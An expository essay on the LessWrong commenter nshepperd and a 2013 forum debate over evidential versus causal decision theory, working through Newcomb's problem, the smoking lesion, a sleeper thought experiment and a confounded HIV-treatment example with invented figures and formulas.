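# nshepperd's LessWrong comments on decision theory, rationality and AI

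## Who nshepperd is on LessWrong, and the decision problems at issue

nshepperd is the handle of a pseudonymous commenter on LessWrong, a discussion forum about rationality, decision-making and artificial intelligence. A programmer with the same handle wrote code for fine-tuning GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 text generator: nshepperd (2019), in *gpt-2*, published the code, and the machine-written verse in *GPT-2 Neural Network Poetry* came from models trained with it. The two are probably the same person, though the link is circumstantial. The commenter once mentioned having written a "quick note on survival time prediction", and an unsigned note on that subject, *Survival Times and Probabilities*, opens with a question from "My acquaintance gwern", the writer who ran the poetry project.

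On LessWrong, nshepperd mostly commented on other people's threads and did not write a systematic body of essays. The comments tend to be short, and many object to one step in someone else's reasoning. The fullest argument comes from a 2013 exchange about evidential decision theory, a rule for making choices that most participants thought was seriously flawed. nshepperd thought it was less flawed than they did but never endorsed it. Some copies of the exchange omit the commenters' names, so identifying nshepperd's comments in them depends on context, mainly a reply in which a critic calls the opposing view "nsheppard-EDT", misspelling the handle.

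### Two rules for choosing

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose when it is uncertain of the outcome. The usual answer is to maximise expected utility, where utility is a number for how much the agent prefers an outcome. Utility need not be proportional to money. In an example from *Decision Theory FAQ* (2013), a LessWrong primer, somebody with no money can choose between a certain $1 million and a 50% chance of $3 million. The gamble has the higher average payout, $1.5 million. But if $1 million is worth 1,000 units of utility to this person and $3 million only 1,500, the gamble has an expected utility of 750 units, so the certain million is the better choice.

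The recipe is to multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability, add up the products, and pick the act with the largest sum. The dispute is over which probability to use. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of an outcome conditional on your choosing the act. Causal decision theory (CDT) uses the probability of the outcome if you bring the act about by intervening. With *a* for the act, *o* for an outcome and U for utility:

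EDT: value of *a* = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

CDT: value of *a* = Σ P(*o* | do(*a*)) × U(*o*)

The terminology notes in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a published conversation between AI researchers and staff of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describe the same contrast. Under EDT you choose the action such that "things go best conditional on your choosing that action", and under CDT you choose the action with the best causal consequences.

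A household fire alarm shows how the two probabilities differ. Suppose that a fire breaks out on one day in a thousand, and that the alarm rings on 95% of days with a fire and 1% of days without one. If you hear it ring, the chance of a fire rises from 0.1% to about 8.7%, because you are now considering only days when the alarm rings, and fires are more common on those days. This is conditioning, and the probability is written P(fire | alarm). Now suppose that you make the alarm ring by pressing the test button. The chance of a fire stays at 0.1%, because you know what set the alarm off. This is intervention, and the probability is written P(fire | do(alarm)), using the do-operator, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

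A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. Here one arrow runs from fire to alarm, and another from fire to smoke damage. Ringing alarms and smoke damage therefore go together although neither affects the other. Fire is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things correlate. Pressing the button cuts the arrow that leads into the alarm, and the correlation with damage goes with it. If *z* stands for the direct causes of the act, the two probabilities differ in a single term:

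P(*o* | *a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*, *z*) × P(*z* | *a*)

P(*o* | do(*a*)) = Σ P(*o* | *a*, *z*) × P(*z*)

Both sums run over the possible values of *z*. Conditioning on the act updates the probabilities of the causes to P(*z* | *a*), while intervening leaves them at P(*z*).

The direction of the arrows is information that a table of how often fires and alarms occur together doesn't contain, because the table fits "fires set off alarms" and "alarms start fires" equally well. A robot that applied EDT to that table would disconnect the alarm, because days when no alarm rings are safer. Critics of EDT call this "managing the news", meaning choosing an act because it would be a good sign, even though it doesn't cause the good outcome. An obvious repair is to add to the table whether anybody tampered with the alarm, so that silence the robot itself caused is no longer a good sign. Much of the 2013 argument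 was over whether such a repair is always available, and whether the repaired rule should still be called EDT.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard test case for the two theories is Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor, whom LessWrong writers usually call Omega, offers you a choice between one opaque box and that box plus $1,000. The predictor has already made a forecast of your choice, and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it foresaw you taking that box alone. These are the payoffs:

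| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice you make, and a dollar counts as one unit of utility. Under EDT, the expected value of one-boxing is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and the expected value of two-boxing is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. So an EDT agent takes one box. With these payoffs, it would do so for any predictor that is more than 50.05% accurate.

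CDT treats the contents of the box as fixed. If the box is full with probability *p*, one-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is. An agent who fully expects to two-box, and so puts *p* at 1%, values one-boxing at $10,000 and two-boxing at $11,000. The difference is still $1,000 if the agent is nearly sure that the million is there.

The case for two-boxing is a dominance argument, because taking both boxes pays more in each column of the table. *Decision Theory FAQ* gives an example where this form of argument fails. Stealing a coat dominates not stealing it, since jail with a coat beats jail without one, and freedom with a coat beats freedom without one. But stealing the coat makes a charge of theft more likely. Dominance is uncontroversial only where the act is independent of the state of the world. In Newcomb's problem, your choice cannot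 *cause* the box to be full or empty, so dominance holds if causal independence is enough, but your choice is strong *evidence* about the box, so dominance fails if evidential independence is required. Most of the disagreement is about which kind of independence a chooser should care about.

One-boxers argue that they leave with more money. With a perfect predictor, they collect $1,000,000 and two-boxers collect $1,000. Defenders of CDT answer that a faulty rule can still give a profitable answer, and that the extra $1,000 is already available when the choice is made. The philosopher David Lewis, who sided with CDT, complained in 1981 that EDT amounts to managing the news and "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with the complaint but not with Lewis's example. They point out that other decision theories also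 favour one-boxing, so it cannot count against EDT in particular. That seems right, which means the case against EDT needs a different problem.

### Seeing the money first

In the transparent Newcomb problem, you see what is in both boxes before choosing. The predictor fills the large box only if it predicts that you would take just that box after seeing it full.

Suppose you look and see the million. EDT conditions on everything you have observed, including the million, so it assigns probability 1 to the million being there whatever you do next. Two-boxing is then worth $1,001,000 and one-boxing $1,000,000, so an EDT agent takes both boxes, as does a CDT agent. But a predictor who foresees this will have left the box empty, so such agents will usually find only $1,000. An agent disposed to leave the $1,000 behind would usually see a full box. Updateless decision theory (UDT), a family of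 theories that choose the best policy in advance, earns more here because it evaluates that disposition before the observation comes in. nshepperd accepted that EDT's two-boxing in this case is "a clear mistake".

### The smoking lesion

Critics usually use the smoking lesion problem to argue against EDT. In this problem, a hidden lesion causes people to smoke and also causes cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. You would enjoy smoking, and you must decide whether to smoke without knowing if you have the lesion.

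As an invented example, suppose that 20% of people have the lesion, and that 80% of those with it smoke, compared with 20% of those without it. Half of the people with the lesion get cancer, compared with 1% of everyone else. Among smokers, half have the lesion and 25.5% get cancer. Among non-smokers, about 6% have the lesion and 3.9% get cancer. If smoking is worth 1 unit of utility and cancer is worth −100, an EDT agent values smoking at −24.5 and abstaining at −3.9, so it abstains.

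CDT cuts the arrow from lesion to smoking, so your chance of having the lesion stays at 20% and your chance of cancer at 10.8% whatever you choose. Smoking has an expected utility of −9.8 and abstaining −10.8, so CDT tells you to smoke. Almost everyone thinks this is the right answer, since abstaining would mean giving up a pleasure without lowering your risk of cancer. But if smoking caused the lesion and the lesion caused cancer, you would have good reason to abstain, even though the table of frequencies could be the same.

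The problem is awkward because it resembles Newcomb's. In the usual causal graph of Newcomb's problem, your earlier disposition causes both the prediction and your choice, just as the lesion causes both the cancer and the smoking, so the two graphs have the same shape. Plain EDT, using the correlations as given, takes one box and gives up smoking, while CDT takes two boxes and smokes. Anyone who wants to take one box and also smoke has to explain why the correlation should count in Newcomb's problem but not in this one. Some defenders of CDT do this by adding an arrow from the choice back to the prediction in Newcomb's problem, which makes CDT take one box as well.

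### Yuan's argument about selection bias

Qiaochu Yuan began the 2013 exchange that July with a LessWrong post arguing that the familiar counterexamples show agents who condition badly, not that choosing by conditional probability is a mistake. A naive EDT agent imagines smoking, looks up how often smokers have the lesion, and applies that frequency to itself. It wrongly treats itself as a random sample of everyone who has smoked. Those people smoked for their own reasons, including the lesion, whereas the agent only imagines smoking to work out what would happen if it did.

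Yuan thought the error was easier to see in sillier cases. People who throw away expensive things are often rich, but imagining yourself throwing out something expensive would not lead you to conclude that you had become rich. You know why you are imagining it, and that knowledge screens off the other possible causes of the act, which blocks the inference to wealth. Ignoring that knowledge is a form of selection bias. The remedy is a better reference class, meaning the group of cases from which an agent draws its frequencies. Yuan suggested using agents sufficiently similar to you who have acted in sufficiently similar circumstances.

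Yuan tentatively credited a further argument to Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on decision theory. If the whole population were naive EDT agents who didn't know whether they had the lesion, none of them would smoke, so there would be no smokers to supply the correlation between smoking and the lesion. Any smokers in the data must therefore either not be naive EDT agents or know whether they have the lesion. In both cases, they are the wrong comparison group for a naive EDT agent who doesn't know its lesion status.

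This is a strong argument against borrowing frequencies from a mixed population, but a weaker defence of EDT, because it leaves open which population to use instead. The defence depends heavily on what counts as "sufficiently similar". If the standard is too loose, the smoking lesion problem returns, and if it is too strict, an agent may have no data at all. The standard also has to preserve the correlation between choice and prediction in Newcomb's problem, which the one-boxer wants to keep.

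Philosophers already had a narrower reply, the tickle defence, which assumes that the lesion causes smoking through an urge the agent can feel. An agent who has noticed the urge then learns nothing more about the lesion from the act of smoking. Yuan thought this defence only patched over a more general problem about reference classes, and was put off by a more elaborate version, the "meta-tickle" defence, which leads to two-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

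Yuan did not claim to know what a sophisticated EDT would look like, but guessed that it would resemble UDT or the related timeless decision theory, in which an agent reasons about being the sort of agent that produces a given choice. Yuan also considered AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, but set it aside because AIXI treats itself as separate from its environment, while the smoking lesion problem depends on an agent's uncertainty about its own internal workings. One commenter asked how useful it was to keep clarifying EDT until it became another theory that already had a name. Others wanted to see the calculation. nshepperd offered one in the comments, which was to draw a causal graph that includes the EDT agent's own decision and then condition on that decision in the ordinary way, without the do-operator.

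## How nshepperd would calculate with evidential decision theory

The proposal answered a direct request. A critic had asked what a version of EDT that wasn't a straw man would look like mathematically, and suspected that it was like insisting that the charitable formula for *x* squared is *x* cubed. nshepperd offered "a first try at formalising it", which amounts to these steps:

1. Draw a causal graph of your own situation, with a node for the decision you are making now.
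2. Set everything you have observed to the value you observed.
3. Take one possible act and condition on it, as if you had learned that you were going to do it.
4. Average over whatever you have not observed, using probabilities that take account of both the observations and the act.
5. Do the same for every other act, and choose the one with the highest expected utility.

If *e* stands for the observations and *h* for the unobserved factors that the act cannot influence, the calculation is:

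value of *a* = Σ P(*h* | *a*, *e*) × P(*o* | *a*, *h*, *e*) × U(*o*)

The sum runs over the values of *h* and the outcomes *o*. CDT uses the same formula, but with P(*h* | *e*) as the first term. So the two rules can give different results only if your act provides information about the unobserved factors that your observations don't. When critics asked why a rule that begins with a causal graph should still be called EDT, nshepperd answered that it never uses the do-operator.

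### Picking up a $5 note

nshepperd's everyday example was noticing a $5 note on the ground and wondering whether to pick it up. The graph is a chain that runs from seeing the note, to trying to pick it up, to the outcome.

Suppose that one stretch of pavement in a hundred has a note on it, and that people bend down on 90% of those stretches but on only one in a thousand of the others. About 90% of the people who bend down then find money. Somebody who knew only this figure might start bending down on bare pavement, hoping to make a note more likely. But an agent following nshepperd's steps has already looked, so the probability of a note is either 1 or 0, whether or not the agent bends down. Bending down gains $5 if there is a note and nothing if there isn't. The correlation between notes and bending no longer affects the comparison, and the agent does what CDT would recommend. It also doesn't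 matter how often people pick up notes they have seen, although a complete graph would have to include that figure.

A realistic graph would contain much more, including everything else you have ever observed and your own state five minutes ago, which partly causes what you do now. nshepperd thought you could leave out nearly all of this. Irrelevant observations make no difference, and unobserved causes average out if you have no reason to think they push the outcome in a particular direction.

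### Newcomb's problem with an earlier self

In Newcomb's problem, your state five minutes ago does matter. nshepperd's graph has arrows from that earlier state to your present choice and to how the predictor fills the boxes. Arrows also run from the choice and the boxes to the payout, so the graph is shaped like a diamond. You can't observe your earlier state, so you have to average over it.

Suppose that half of all players arrive disposed to take one box and half to take both, that 99% of each group act on their disposition, and that the predictor reads dispositions without error. Conditioning on one-boxing raises the probability that you arrived as a one-boxer, and so that the box is full, from 50% to 99%. Conditioning on two-boxing lowers it to 1%. The expected values are $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, the same as with a predictor that is right 99% of the time. Under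 CDT, applied to the same graph, the probability stays at 50% and the expected values are $500,000 and $501,000, so a CDT agent takes both boxes.

The critic thought that causal decision theorists who two-box have drawn the wrong graph. If the predictor is perfect, the critic argued, you can't arrive as a one-boxer and then switch after the predictor fills the boxes, so either you are choosing what sort of agent to have been five minutes ago, or your decision affects the boxes directly. In either case, an arrow should run from the decision to something in the past, and with that arrow CDT takes one box too. nshepperd replied that arrows running backwards in time were not trivial to justify, though some notion of "logical causality" might justify them.

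### Staying in bed to keep it morning

The critic's larger worry was that the same method would recommend managing the news in other cases, such as staying in bed in the hope that it will still be morning when you get up. It is usually early when people are still in bed, so staying in bed is a sign that it is early.

nshepperd answered by asking where the correlation comes from. People look at a clock, or at the light outside, and get up because of what they see. If you have looked at the clock too, you know the time, and staying in bed can tell you nothing more about it. If you haven't looked, you can't be deciding on the basis of the time, so the mechanism that produced the correlation is absent in your case, and your graph should have no arrow from the time to your decision. In both cases P(*h* | *a*, *e*) equals P(*h* | *e*), and you have no news to manage.

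nshepperd generalised from this. A person who does something *in order to* receive good news is behaving differently from the people whose behaviour made it good news in the first place. People who carry umbrellas have usually seen rain clouds, but carrying one to find out that it will rain is a different act with a different cause. nshepperd also gave a deliberately grim example, that killing puppies in the hope that there is a good reason for it doesn't correlate with there being a good reason. "EDT, done right, is aware of that."

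This is persuasive for many cases, probably including most of those where people would be tempted to call EDT absurd. But it relies on knowing why a correlation exists, and the critic asked how a decision-maker could tell which correlations were broken without using the do-operator. nshepperd had kept the arrow from the unobserved earlier state to the choice in Newcomb's problem, but removed the arrow from the unobserved time to the choice in the bed example. The critic saw no structural difference between the two cases.

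nshepperd's reason for treating them differently was about the data. In Newcomb's problem, the correlation between the earlier state and the choice shows up among players who did not know their earlier state. In the bed example, it shows up only among people who had observed the time. So the first correlation applies to an agent who lacks the information, and the second doesn't.

### The sleeper without a clock

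The critic, probably another LessWrong commenter named Vaniver, then built a case to remove that difference. This was the strongest objection to nshepperd's method in the exchange. The attribution to Vaniver is an inference.

A person always goes to sleep at the same time and wakes after a random interval, in a room with blackout curtains and no clock. The sleeper then decides whether to get up or go back to sleep. Historically, the sleeper has always gone back to sleep when it was before 7 am and always got up when it was after 7 am. The boss's alarm rings at 7 am, and the sleeper counts as late only if the boss gets to work first. Every part of this has a counterpart in nshepperd's Newcomb graph:

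| Newcomb's problem | The sleeper |
|---|---|
| Your state five minutes ago | The time |
| Whether you take one box | Whether you get up |
| Whether the predictor fills the box | Whether the boss gets up |
| Your payout | Whether you are late |

The objection included no probabilities of being late, so the ones here are invented. Suppose that before 7 am, the sleeper is certain to be on time if they get up and has a 20% chance of being late if they go back to sleep. After 7 am, the chance of being late is 50% if they get up and 100% if they go back to sleep. Getting up is therefore better at either time, just as taking both boxes pays more whether or not the opaque box is full.

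If we apply nshepperd's Newcomb calculation to this graph, conditioning on getting up makes it certain that it is after 7 am, so the chance of being late is 50%. Conditioning on going back to sleep makes it certain that it is before 7 am, so the chance is only 20%, and the calculation recommends going back to sleep. In CDT, the choice doesn't change the probability that it is after 7 am. If it is after 7 am half the time when the sleeper wakes, CDT puts the chance of being late at 25% after getting up and 60% after going back to sleep, so it recommends getting up.

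The critic thought this was fatal. The two graphs differ only in the names of their nodes, so a calculation that gives the sensible answer in both would have to depend on the names. It would have to include a way to interpret the names, or else somebody would have to adjust it by hand each time. The critic admitted that a perfect historical record was unrealistic, but pointed out that a looser correlation would leave the shape of the graph unchanged.

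### Whether nshepperd's replies answer it

nshepperd first protested that you can turn any ordinary situation into the smoking lesion "by postulating mysterious correlations". A straightforward correlation, in nshepperd's sense, arises because people observe something and act on it. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion somehow makes people smoke without their observing it, and the problem assumes that it would influence an EDT agent in the same way. nshepperd doubted this, because an EDT agent decides only on the basis of its preferences and observations, so it is unclear how its decision could correlate with anything else.

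The critic didn't think the distinction was useful, and cited an Israeli study in which parole decisions correlated with the time since the board's last break. Nobody familiar with the system had expected this, but fatigue or low blood sugar could explain it. Real decisions can depend on things the people making them haven't noticed.

nshepperd tried to remove the mystery by saying how the lesion might work. If it makes you smoke even after you have decided not to, then it isn't a cause of your decision, and you should decide to smoke. If it works by changing your preferences or your way of deciding, the analysis is harder, and nshepperd said that attempting it "made my head hurt". The tentative conclusion was that EDT would abstain only if you could somehow remain ignorant of your own decision or preferences while carrying out EDT.

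The most relevant reply to the sleeper example is that the correct graph depends on why this person always got up after 7 am. nshepperd made the same point with an example from another commenter, Jiro, in which everyone with a certain lesion jumps into a volcano and nobody else does. Suppose all of those people had followed the rule "check if I have the lesion, if so, jump". An EDT agent follows a different rule, so their behavior doesn't show that its decision also depends on the lesion. Critics who put the historical frequencies into EDT were giving it a false description of the agent's situation, which nshepperd compared to the programmer's "garbage in, garbage out". They failed to notice the error because CDT cuts the arrows into the decision, so a wrong arrow there does no harm under CDT.

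This reply has some force in the sleeper's case. A sleeper who used EDT with the same preferences and no information about the time would have decided the same way on every waking, as in Yuan's population of EDT agents, so getting up could not have become correlated with its being 7 am. Either the sleeper decided some other way, and the record doesn't apply to an EDT agent, or the sleeper had a clue, such as feeling rested. An agent who notices the clue can condition on it, and getting up then adds no evidence about the time.

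The same reasoning could also undermine the answer in Newcomb's problem. EDT agents with the same preferences and observations would all choose alike there too, so a record that contains both one-boxers and two-boxers must come partly from people who were deciding in other ways. If that is enough to discard the sleeper's record, nshepperd needs a reason to keep the Newcomb record. The obvious reason is that the predictor foresees any player's choice, whatever rule the player follows, while the time of day has nothing to do with the sleeper's rule. But the diamond-shaped graph doesn't include this fact about the predictor, so the critic was right that the graph and the conditioning step don't distinguish the two cases by themselves. nshepperd's replies explain why a sensible person would treat the cases differently, but they rely mostly on reasoning done before the calculation starts.

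The critic made two further objections. First, the defence proves too much. If everything we knew about falling off cliffs came from drunk people, they wouldn't have been using EDT either. If adopting EDT might break the correlation between smoking and the lesion, it is hard to see what *within EDT* stops it from also breaking the correlation between drinking near a cliff and falling off. Second, learning a model and deciding with it are separate tasks. The critic remembered a professor who taught decision analysis to petroleum engineers. When he told them to suppose a 40% chance of striking oil, they would ask what kind of rock it was, which matters for estimating the 40% but not for learning what to do with it. nshepperd took the opposite view, that you can't state the correlations of an EDT agent's decision until you know what EDT decides.

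Another commenter, probably not nshepperd, pointed out that this view creates its own problem. If the model has to include the fact that the agent uses EDT, an ideal reasoner could work out which act EDT will choose. Any other act would then be impossible, and probabilities conditional on it would be undefined. The definition also looks circular, because the model and EDT's choice depend on each other. The critic suggested that the agent need only assume that it *saw itself* doing the act. But an agent that knows it follows EDT can infer from this that EDT recommended the act, so the same problem returns.

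nshepperd's last line of defence was to limit the claim. The critic had appealed to a LessWrong norm of arguing with the least convenient version of a hypothetical, and nshepperd answered that somebody who says EDT doesn't *normally* break isn't refuted by a case in which it does. The critic replied that Newtonian dynamics also goes wrong only in edge cases. Both points seem fair, and they leave nshepperd with a claim about ordinary decisions, not a general defence of the theory.

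### Where nshepperd thought EDT fails

nshepperd insisted on that limit. "I'm not actually advocating EDT", one comment begins, and a later one adds, "I don't even like EDT". The reason given was EDT's two-boxing in the transparent Newcomb problem.

The mistake comes from the same step that gave the right answer with the $5 note. Once you have observed something, its probability is 1 and no act can be evidence against it. This is why you don't bend down on bare pavement, but it also keeps you from treating the million as dependent on your willingness to leave the $1,000 behind. Isaacs and Levinstein discuss a related case where the experimenters will reveal the contents of the opaque box before you choose, unless you pay them $1. An EDT agent pays not to know, because it expects to take both boxes if it knows the contents and one box if it doesn't.

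nshepperd also sketched a way out. The graph could contain a more abstract node for "what this decision theory recommends", which is a mathematical fact and not an event in anybody's brain. Arrows would run from this node to your act and to the predictor's forecast, since both depend on what the theory recommends. The same node could be a parent of every place in the universe where something carries out that decision theory. You would then choose the value of the node that leads to the highest utility. nshepperd expected the result to resemble UDT, which LessWrong writer Wei Dai proposed, and wasn't sure that it could still be called causal decision theory.

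nshepperd made this suggestion in only a few sentences and didn't apply it to the sleeper, but it supplies the structural difference that the critic had asked for. In Newcomb's problem, the new node has an arrow to the predictor's forecast. In the sleeper's case, it has an arrow to the decision to get up but none to the time or the boss's alarm. An agent choosing the node's value should therefore one-box in the first case and get up in the second, regardless of how the nodes are labelled.

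It can also handle the transparent Newcomb problem if the node stands for a whole policy and you evaluate that policy before taking the observation into account, as UDT does. But such an agent no longer conditions on its present act and all its observations, so it has given up the procedure nshepperd set out to defend.

### A later case of managing the news

Isaacs and Levinstein discuss functional decision theory, a relative of UDT that resembles nshepperd's sketch. Under this theory, you treat your decision procedure as an abstract object, like a computer program, and consider what would follow if it gave a different output. The theory also recommends taking one box, but without managing the news, so Isaacs and Levinstein use a different case, Torture, to show that EDT does involve managing the news.

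John's captors toss a fair coin. They will release him unharmed if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. Before he learns the result, he goes through two rounds in which a light flashes. After heads, each flash is green with 90% probability, and after tails, each is red with 90% probability. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that any later flash is also red. His captors erase his memory between the rounds, so he doesn't know which round he is in, but he is certain that he would make the same choice each time he saw red. He now sees a red light.

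If John is someone who doesn't pay, a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he is someone who pays, a red light in the second round is weaker evidence, because the light will be red whenever it was red in the first round, whatever the coin would otherwise have produced. If the brightness of the lights varies between rounds, which avoids a dispute about how to reason when two experiences are identical, a payer who sees red has about an 86.7% chance of torture. Under EDT, John should therefore pay, as long as he cares enough about torture and little enough about a dollar. But paying doesn't affect the coin, and payers are tortured exactly as often as non-payers. They only see more red lights, so each one is weaker evidence of torture.

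nshepperd's defence doesn't help here. It works by showing that a correlation comes from other people, who knew something or followed a different rule, and so doesn't apply to the agent. In Torture, the correlation comes from John's certainty about his own choices, and an accurate model of John as an EDT agent would still contain it. Isaacs and Levinstein also argue that the tickle defence fails, because what matters is the choice John makes and not any urge he could notice beforehand. They concede that a further requirement, that an act must still look best once you have decided on it, would plausibly change the verdict, but they regard this as a departure from classic EDT.

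So nshepperd's statement that managing the news "doesn't work" was too strong, at least for the standard form of the theory. The narrower claim, that EDT doesn't normally break, still holds, because people rarely face memory erasure and rigged lights. Choosing a policy in advance, as UDT does, also avoids the mistake. Before the first flash, John's chance of torture is 50% whether or not he plans to pay on seeing red, and planning to pay costs him $1.09 on average.

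## Whether the method survives misleading medical data

Ilya Shpitser, a specialist in causal inference, wanted to see how EDT would handle a problem that doctors face. He asked whether an EDT agent would give patients HAART, a combination of drugs that suppresses HIV. Patients who get HAART die more often than patients who don't, because doctors give it to the sickest people, and in Shpitser's example nobody recorded how sick each patient was. An agent that withheld HAART because of the raw death rates would cause more patients to die.

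An invented example shows how misleading those rates can be. A hospital has 100 severe cases and 100 mild ones:

| | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80 | 40 (50%) | 20 | 14 (70%) |
| Mild | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| All | 100 | 41 (41%) | 100 | 22 (22%) |

The drug helps both groups, but treated patients die almost twice as often as untreated ones. Treating everyone would give a death rate of 27.5%, and treating nobody would give 40%.

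nshepperd's method copes with this table. A doctor who knows that a case is severe conditions on that and compares 50% with 70%. A doctor who has no idea how severe the case is can't be choosing on that basis, so the choice is no evidence about severity, just as staying in bed is no evidence about the time. The patient is as likely to be a severe case as a mild one either way, and the doctor compares 27.5% with 40%.

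If the hospital never recorded severity, only the bottom row is left. A poison given to patients at random that raised the death rate from 22% to 41% would produce the same row. Nobody could tell the two apart from those figures, whatever decision theory they used.

### The two-stage problem

Yuan replied to Shpitser that nobody can give the right answer if it depends on information that the problem withholds. Yuan also repeated that patients who got HAART in the past are the wrong reference class, and added that in real life people can collect more information. Shpitser objected that statisticians had spent a century finding ways around confounders they couldn't observe, and that telling them to observe the confounder was like telling somebody with a hard computational problem to buy more hardware.

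Yuan was right about the bottom row, but that row is only part of Shpitser's problem. Patients can get HAART twice. Researchers assign the first course at random and later measure the patient's vital signs, which a doctor uses to decide on the second course, following a known policy. Then the patient lives or dies. Underlying health, which nobody records, affects both the vital signs and survival. Shpitser supplied the causal graph and allowed unlimited records, so the only remaining question was what to calculate from them.

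The calculation is easy to get wrong. In another invented example, half of the patients are robust and never die. The other half are frail, and 60% of them die with no treatment, 50% with one course and 40% with both. Robust patients always have good vital signs. Frail patients have bad ones, except that the first course gives half of them good ones. The doctor gives the second course to 90% of patients with bad vital signs and 10% of those with good ones. Three ways of estimating the death rate give these results:

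| | Both courses | Neither course |
|---|---|---|
| Raw death rates | 33.3% | 6.0% |
| Usual adjustment for vital signs | 23.3% | 22.5% |
| g-formula | 20.0% | 30.0% |

Only the last row is correct. The usual adjustment compares patients with the same vital signs, then averages the results, weighted by how common those signs are. But an untreated patient with good vital signs must be robust, while a treated one may be frail and have been helped by the drug. Among patients with good vital signs, 13.3% of those who had both courses die, while none of those who had neither die, so the drug looks deadly. Shpitser noted that specialists made this kind of mistake until the late 1980s.

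The g-formula corrects it by changing one term. With *a*₀ and *a*₁ for the two treatment decisions, *l* for the vital signs and *y* for death, it is:

P(*y* | do(*a*₀, *a*₁)) = Σ P(*y* | *a*₀, *a*₁, *l*) × P(*l* | *a*₀)

The last term in the usual adjustment is P(*l*), which ignores the effect of the first course on the vital signs. Everything on the right-hand side comes from the records. The causal graph shows that this is the right sum.

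### nshepperd's answer

nshepperd's first reply was that Shpitser had put the question to the wrong part of the mind. (The names are missing from copies of this exchange too, but the replies run on into the comment about the $5 note, so they are almost certainly nshepperd's.) You find out that your shoelaces are undone by looking at your feet, and only then does a decision theory have anything to do. Working out whether HAART helps people is likewise a job for statistics. EDT and CDT need different probabilities, but neither theory tells you how to estimate them.

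Shpitser thought that a decision theory implies a way of getting its numbers from data, and that EDT's way was to compare the death rates of treated and untreated patients. nshepperd asked what would happen if half the records were about hamsters. Nobody would count those records, because the decision concerns a human patient, and no serious defender of EDT would ignore other relevant differences between the records either. Shpitser replied that there were no hamsters in the problem and asked again for an answer.

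nshepperd then gave one, which was to put an EDT agent in place of each decision-maker. The agent deciding on the second course has seen the vital signs, so it conditions on them. Underlying health can affect its decision only through what it has seen, and conditioning on the act therefore gives the same probability as intervening. The agent deciding on the first course hasn't seen any vital signs, so it doesn't condition on them, but it does have to work out what the later agent will do.

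In the invented example, the second course lowers the death rate or leaves it unchanged for every combination of first course and vital signs, so the later agent gives it. Knowing this, the earlier agent compares a death rate of 20% with the first course to 25% without it, and gives the first course too. The agent has in effect computed the g-formula without using the do-operator. nshepperd's version made a small mistake by ignoring the arrow in Shpitser's graph from the first treatment decision to the second. The later agent can account for that arrow by conditioning on whether the patient had the first course.

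The challenge therefore has an answer, at least for this graph. nshepperd had been less reliable on the statistics, calling the g-formula "an ad-hoc frequentist device". Shpitser objected that the formula just links the do-operator to observational data and has nothing to do with the dispute between frequentists and Bayesians, and nshepperd conceded that this was probably right.

### Learning a model and then choosing

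The hospital's doctors treated people partly because they looked ill. An EDT agent that sees only a chart chooses differently, and nshepperd thought it was plainly wrong to apply the correlations from the doctors' choices to the agent. Jiro's volcano case is the extreme version. As nshepperd told it, people check for a lesion and jump only if they have it.

Suppose one person in a thousand has this lesion. In the historical record, the probability of having it is 100% for jumpers and 0% for everyone else. For an EDT agent, the probability is 0.1% if the agent hasn't checked for the lesion and either 0% or 100% if it has, whether or not the agent jumps. Nobody should jump in any of these cases, so the example doesn't test EDT's recommendation. It only shows that probabilities that are accurate for the jumpers in the record can be wrong for the agent.

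This led nshepperd to the stronger claim that any decision problem requires you to learn a causal model from data first. That is slightly at odds with the shoelaces example. If learning is a separate task, a critic should be able to stipulate a finished model and ask what EDT does with it, as in the smoking lesion problem. nshepperd again answered that such a model has to be true of an EDT agent.

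The critics moved in the opposite direction. One of them distinguished two views of what a decision theory does: it turns either a description of a problem or a finished model into an act. This critic preferred to judge each theory together with the standard method of supplying its input, which for EDT meant raw conditional frequencies. Later in the thread, the critics objected that nshepperd would not keep learning separate from choosing, so each side wanted the separation when it helped their case.

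### The second half of CDT

One critic concluded that "nsheppard-EDT" was really the second half of CDT. On this reading, nshepperd starts with a causal model, uses the do-operator to cut the arrows into the act, and then conditions on the act in the resulting model, which would make the whole procedure CDT under another name. nshepperd replied, "Whatever. I give up."

The description is wrong because nshepperd never cuts those arrows, so the method leads to one-boxing on the same Newcomb graph where CDT leads to two-boxing. The two methods give the same answer about HAART because nothing unobserved influences both the agent's decision and the patient's death.

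A weaker objection remains, which is that nshepperd needs causal knowledge to build the model. Shpitser thought this alone disqualified the method as EDT. He held that EDT could use only the joint distribution of the observed variables (the full table of how often each combination of values occurs), and that anyone who mentioned confounders or causes was using CDT by definition. This part of the dispute is about what to call the method. nshepperd's rule is EDT if the term means choosing by probabilities conditional on the act, but not if it also rules out causal assumptions.

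In a later exchange with Shpitser, a commenter who is very probably nshepperd said that in practice you would combine Pearl's causal analysis with "some highly unproven assumptions (ie. common sense)" to derive a probability distribution for your actual situation. The commenter didn't regard this as cheating, because causal decision theorists rely on common sense too. They assume that the positions of the stars make no difference, and that HAART, because it works on human biology, will work on the next patient much as it did on the last.

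### Bayesian networks and causal models

The substantive question is whether an agent that only conditions can learn which way the arrows point. nshepperd had joked that anyone who found the word "causal" too icky could call the graphs Bayes nets. A Bayesian network also has variables and arrows, but its arrows only summarise which variables are independent of each other. Shpitser replied that a Bayesian network is not a causal model, and left that part of the discussion in some frustration.

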